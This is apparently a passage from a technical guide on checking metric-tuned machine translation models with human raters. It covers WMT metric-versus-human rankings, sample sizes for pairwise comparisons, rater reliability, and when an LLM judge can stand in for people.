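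The team also needs to read some outputs from a run that never crosses the threshold, because an error the metrics share would not trigger the alarm. It can read a fixed number of random outputs at a few points chosen before training. If it reads 100 outputs and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 3%, which still allows up to 30 bad translations in its test set of 1,000.

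## Settling the question with human raters

A third metric can't settle a disagreement between two others if it shares errors with one of them, and a team rarely knows whether it does. The team can find out directly how people would rate the new outputs by asking them to rate a sample.

Metrics can agree closely overall even when some of them barely track human ratings of the best translations. *In the Blind* scored about 80,000 candidate translations with MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET, and the three metrics correlated with each other at 0.79 to 0.87, mostly because they all separated usable translations from broken ones. Among the 1,409 WMT25 translations that people had rated best for their paragraph, scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi.

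Human raters make mistakes too, but training on a metric doesn't favor outputs that exploit those mistakes. In the summarization experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, the reward model had learned from people's choices, and new raters still noticed the overoptimization.

### Metric rankings and human rankings at WMT

WMT, which has ranked the same systems by metrics and by human ratings, provides the largest public test. In 2024, Unbabel-Tower70B chose its outputs with COMET, one of the metrics in AutoRank, the organizers' combined score. It ranked first by AutoRank in all 11 translation directions, but *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that it won only eight by human judgment.

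Even eight is a generous count, because a system wins if, with the human reference excluded, it is in the top group that significance tests can't cleanly divide. Unbabel's entry counted as a winner from English to Japanese with the sixth-highest score among the machine systems. It had the highest score outright in one direction, English to Czech.

The same thing happened a year later with a different system and metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model built on Tencent's Hunyuan, was trained by reinforcement learning on two rewards, xCOMET-XXL and the grades of an LLM judge. It ranked first in AutoRank in 15 of the 16 translation directions that people also rated. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human scores that made it the best machine system in only one of them, English to Korean.

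The table gives some results for both systems. AutoRank placed them first in every row. Human scores run from 0 to 100, and the ranks count the human reference as an entry.

| Year and system | Direction | Human rank | Human score | Best other machine system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Unbabel | English to Czech | 2 | 91.6 | 91.2 |
| 2024, Unbabel | English to Icelandic | 4 | 80.2 | 84.3 |
| 2024, Unbabel | English to Spanish | 5–9 | 88.9 | 93.4 |
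| 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT | English to Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT | English to Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT | English to Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT | English to Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The metrics did not detect a total failure in Arabic. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian Arabic, and CometKiwi, one of AutoRank's metrics, doesn't receive the name of the target language. AutoRank's two LLM judges did receive it, but the model still came first.

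Neither system was bad. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best of the smaller open models in 10 translation directions, and human raters ranked it second for English to Czech and English to Russian, ahead of much larger models. The human ratings show that the metrics overstated its lead, but not whether training on those metrics helped, because nobody rated the same model without that training.

WMT25 contains one rough before-and-after comparison. The organizers entered Command A, a large model from Cohere, and a team entered CommandA-WMT, which added preference tuning and MBR decoding to the same base model. People rated both in eight translation directions. CommandA-WMT had the better AutoRank in all eight and the better human score in six, including a gain of 6.2 points from English to Czech. But its human score was 1.2 points lower from Czech to German, and in Egyptian Arabic it scored 34.6, against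 74.0 for Command A. The tuning seems to have helped in most directions, but the automatic ranking did not show where it had done harm.

After 2024, the organizers first tried to improve the automatic ranking by adding LLM judges, partly to reduce its bias towards systems that use metrics to choose their outputs. Some teams then used the same judging method as a reward. The automatic ranking also determined which systems people rated, so a system that scored too low on the metrics might never have reached a rater. In the Arabic task, about half of the systems got no human ratings.

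For its 2026 evaluation, WMT announced that it would drop the preliminary automatic ranking and have people rate every entry except obviously broken ones (WMT, 2026). To keep this affordable, it gives weaker systems fewer and fewer ratings as the evaluation goes on.

For its entry in the 2026 human evaluation, *In the Blind* used seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to translate the same documents. A program then picked one translation of each document, mainly by MetricX score. The picks were on a par with the strongest systems where they came from a leading commercial model, but up to 17 points below them where they didn't. Because 55% of the picks came from open models, always using one of the commercial models would probably have worked better.

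### Designing the comparison

A team with one fine-tuned model needs a much smaller human evaluation than WMT's. A rater sees a source text and two translations, one from the model just before the disputed training step and one from just after it, and says which is better or that they are equal. The rater doesn't know which model wrote which translation, and a program randomizes the order of the translations for each text.

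Raters have to read both languages well. Someone who reads only English will probably accept a fluent sentence that the model invented, and someone who compares the output with a reference translation will penalize wording that differs from it, much as BLEU does.

The texts given to raters should come from the translation directions and domains where the metrics disagree. Rating Shy-hunyuan-MT only in Italian, where it did well, would not have shown how good its Arabic was, and the blind test of ALMA-R left out the directions from English, where BLEU fell most. Domain matters too. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) reports in its title that people disagree with translation metrics on unseen domains.

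In *FiRE* (2026), annotators compared translations into Chinese from six systems, two at a time. They agreed strongly with each other, which the paper says is because ranking pairs by explicit criteria is simpler and less ambiguous than scoring. They also called fewer ties on overall quality than on individual criteria. The individual criteria are still worth including if the team suspects a trade-off between accuracy and fluency.

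The team also needs to know whether its raters are paying attention. In 2024, WMT hid 12 deliberately damaged translations in every 100 items, and in the final data 96% of them scored below the originals. WMT dropped this check in 2025 as costly and unreliable. Instead, all raters for a given language completed one shared task, which lets the organizers estimate how strict and reliable each rater is. Pearmut, WMT's annotation software for 2026, is free to install, so a small team doesn't have to build its own.

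### How many judgments the team needs

Suppose raters prefer the new model 55% of the time, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. Leaving ties aside, the number of independent comparisons is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2},$$

where $p$ is the true preference. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With $p = 0.55$, the result is 783. The number grows quickly as the preference gets weaker:

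| True preference | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Many published comparisons use around 50 texts, which is enough only for a preference of about 70%.

The effect of ties depends on what the 55% means. If it is the preference among pairs where the rater chose a side, and 30% of pairs are ties, the team needs 783 decided pairs, or about 1,120 pairs in total. If raters had to choose a side on every pair, the 55% could instead come from 40% real wins, 30% real losses and 30% ties split evenly by guessing. Letting those raters say "equal" removes the guesses, so the preference among decided pairs rises to 57% and about 550 comparisons in total are enough. Allowing ties is therefore usually worthwhile, as long as the team reports them separately.

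At WMT in 2024, raters took 22 seconds on average to mark errors in a short segment and score it. In 2025, they often took around 80 seconds for a paragraph of about 100 words. At those speeds, rating both outputs in 783 pairs would take about 10 hours for short segments or 35 hours for paragraphs. Choosing the better output without marking errors should be faster.

Some judgments will be unusable. In *METC* (2026), a study of systems that correct grammar, professional annotators couldn't fully score 19% of the English assignments and 3% of the German ones. With a 19% loss, the team would have to assign about 970 pairs to end up with 783.

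### Spending a small budget where metrics disagree

If the team can collect only 300 comparisons, it can learn more by choosing them well. Pairs with identical or nearly identical translations mostly produce ties. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) tested several ways of choosing items for translation and summarization. Picking items where metric scores vary most between systems, or where the outputs differ most, beat random choice. About 70% of the test data gave the same result as the full set.

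WMT25 rated only the half of its test data whose translations varied most, as measured by chrF. This suits a competition, which aims to rank systems correctly, but the scores describe texts on which systems differ rather than the average text.

For a fine-tuned model, that difference can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the German-to-English team's metrics disagree strongly on 200 of its 1,000 sentences. It draws 150 of these at random, plus 150 of the other 800. Leaving ties aside, raters prefer the new model in 40% of the first group and 56% of the second. Pooled, that is 144 wins in 300, or 48%, which suggests the new model is slightly worse. But the first group makes up half of the sample and only a fifth of the test set. Weighting each group by its real share gives

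$$0.2 \times 40\% + 0.8 \times 56\% = 52.8\%.$$

The margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points, so the overall result is still undecided. A plain random sample of 300 would have had a slightly smaller margin of 5.7 points. The team gave up some precision but can see, as it could not from an average alone, that the new model loses where the metrics disagree, which is where exploitation was most likely.

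Reweighting works only if every sentence had a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the team had rated just the 200 most disputed sentences, no weighting could recover the average, because the other 800 had no chance of selection. The team would also have missed errors the metrics share.

### What raters miss and where they differ

Professional raters overlook many errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, annotators checked WMT translations using a more careful protocol. They found 90% of the errors that WMT's own raters had marked, while WMT's raters had marked only 21% of the errors the new annotators found. Two automatic detectors, xCOMET and a GPT-4o judge, covered 33 to 44% of the new annotators' errors. Their higher coverage doesn't make them better raters than people, because a detector that marks a lot of text will cover more errors by chance, and xCOMET marks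 far more than people do.

If missed errors are equally common in both models' outputs, the difference between the models looks smaller than it is, but the better model still scores higher. The greater risk is that metric tuning may replace clumsy errors that raters notice with fluent ones that they miss, such as a changed number in a smooth sentence. The team should therefore run the automated checks on the same outputs and show raters any mismatch after they have given their first verdict.

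Raters also disagree about where the errors are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) measured how much the errors marked by two people overlapped, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and found at most 0.51. Agreement on which segments contained no error was at most 0.15.

In the WMT25 shared task, the correlation between raters' scores ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. A high correlation can mean that the systems differed widely in quality, as they did for Egyptian Arabic, where human scores ranged from 0.9 to 78.5. For English to Chinese, where most of the systems were good, the correlation was 0.23.

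Some disagreement among raters comes from unclear instructions. A researcher with translation experience checked the WMT25 ratings for Serbian and found that some raters had marked every word as an error because the text was in the Latin script instead of Cyrillic. Their scores for such text ranged from 10 to 90. Elsewhere they had failed to mark words that don't exist in Serbian. The team should decide beforehand how much raters should lower the score for the wrong script or any other fault it expects.

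Rater errors make a real preference look weaker. Suppose the new translation is better in 60% of pairs, but each rater picks the wrong one a quarter of the time. Raters would then prefer the new translation in 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 55%, of pairs, and the team would need 783 comparisons instead of 194. This error rate is realistic, since two such raters would agree on 62.5% of pairs, close to the 60% that Stiennon and colleagues reported for their hardest summaries.

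If the team has enough texts, using one rater per pair takes fewer judgments in total than having three people judge each pair and taking the majority. In this example, majority voting raises the observed preference to 57% and reduces the number of pairs needed to 413, but those pairs take 1,239 judgments. A second rater for about 100 pairs is still useful for measuring agreement.

Length can influence human raters as well as metrics, as it did in the same summarization study. If the new model writes longer outputs, the team should also report the preference among pairs of similar length. In translation, length bias matters most when the extra words add content that isn't in the source. A rater who checks the translation against the source should catch that.

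### When an LLM judge can stand in for people

Developers already rely on LLM judges, which cost far less than human raters. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol to grade accuracy and fluency separately, on the grounds that xCOMET and MetricX no longer track human ratings well. The test texts came out after Cohere finished building its model, so the model can't have learned from them.

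LLM judges sometimes agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In the grammar study, they matched human verdicts on error labels 62 to 71% of the time, while two humans matched each other 64 to 65% of the time. On English, however, both judges rated one system slightly above its rival, while the professionals rated it slightly below. The two systems were too close for the human ratings to separate, and a fine-tuned model is often just as close to the model it was tuned from.

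Collecting more data won't remove a judge's consistent biases, because they don't average out. Suppose a judge compares all 1,000 of the team's pairs and picks the new model in 58%. That result is highly statistically significant, but it only shows that the judge favours the new model. If people rate a random 200 of those pairs and prefer the new model in 51%, while the judge picked it in 57% of the same 200, most of the apparent gain is the judge's bias.

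The team can still use the judge to make the human sample more informative. The judge favoured the new model slightly less in the 200 pairs than in the full 1,000, so the sample was probably a little unlucky for it, and the team can adjust the human figure upwards. How much this helps depends on the share $a$ of pairs on which judge and rater agree. If each picks the new model about half the time, the adjustment can replace at most a share

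$$(2a-1)^2$$

of the human judgments. With 70% agreement that is 16%, which would reduce 783 comparisons to about 660. With 85% agreement it is 49%. A judge that agrees with people only as often as they agree with each other therefore saves little, unless the team accepts its biases.

Whether those biases are acceptable depends first on how the team built the model. Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward used DeepSeek V3 as its judge, while AutoRank's average included scores from GPT-4.1 and Command A, which used a related prompt. Although the judges came from different developers, AutoRank still placed the model first where people ranked it eighth or lower. A judge can reasonably replace human raters only if neither it nor a closely related model supplied rewards, preference labels or training text, and the team has compared its judgments with people's on outputs from these two models.

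Tuning on a metric tends to inflate the scores given by any judge that shares the metric's errors. So if a judge still scores the new model clearly lower, it is probably right, and the German-to-English team could go back to its training data without paying raters. If the judge scores the new model higher, the cause could be real improvement or a shared error, so that result is the one worth checking with human raters.
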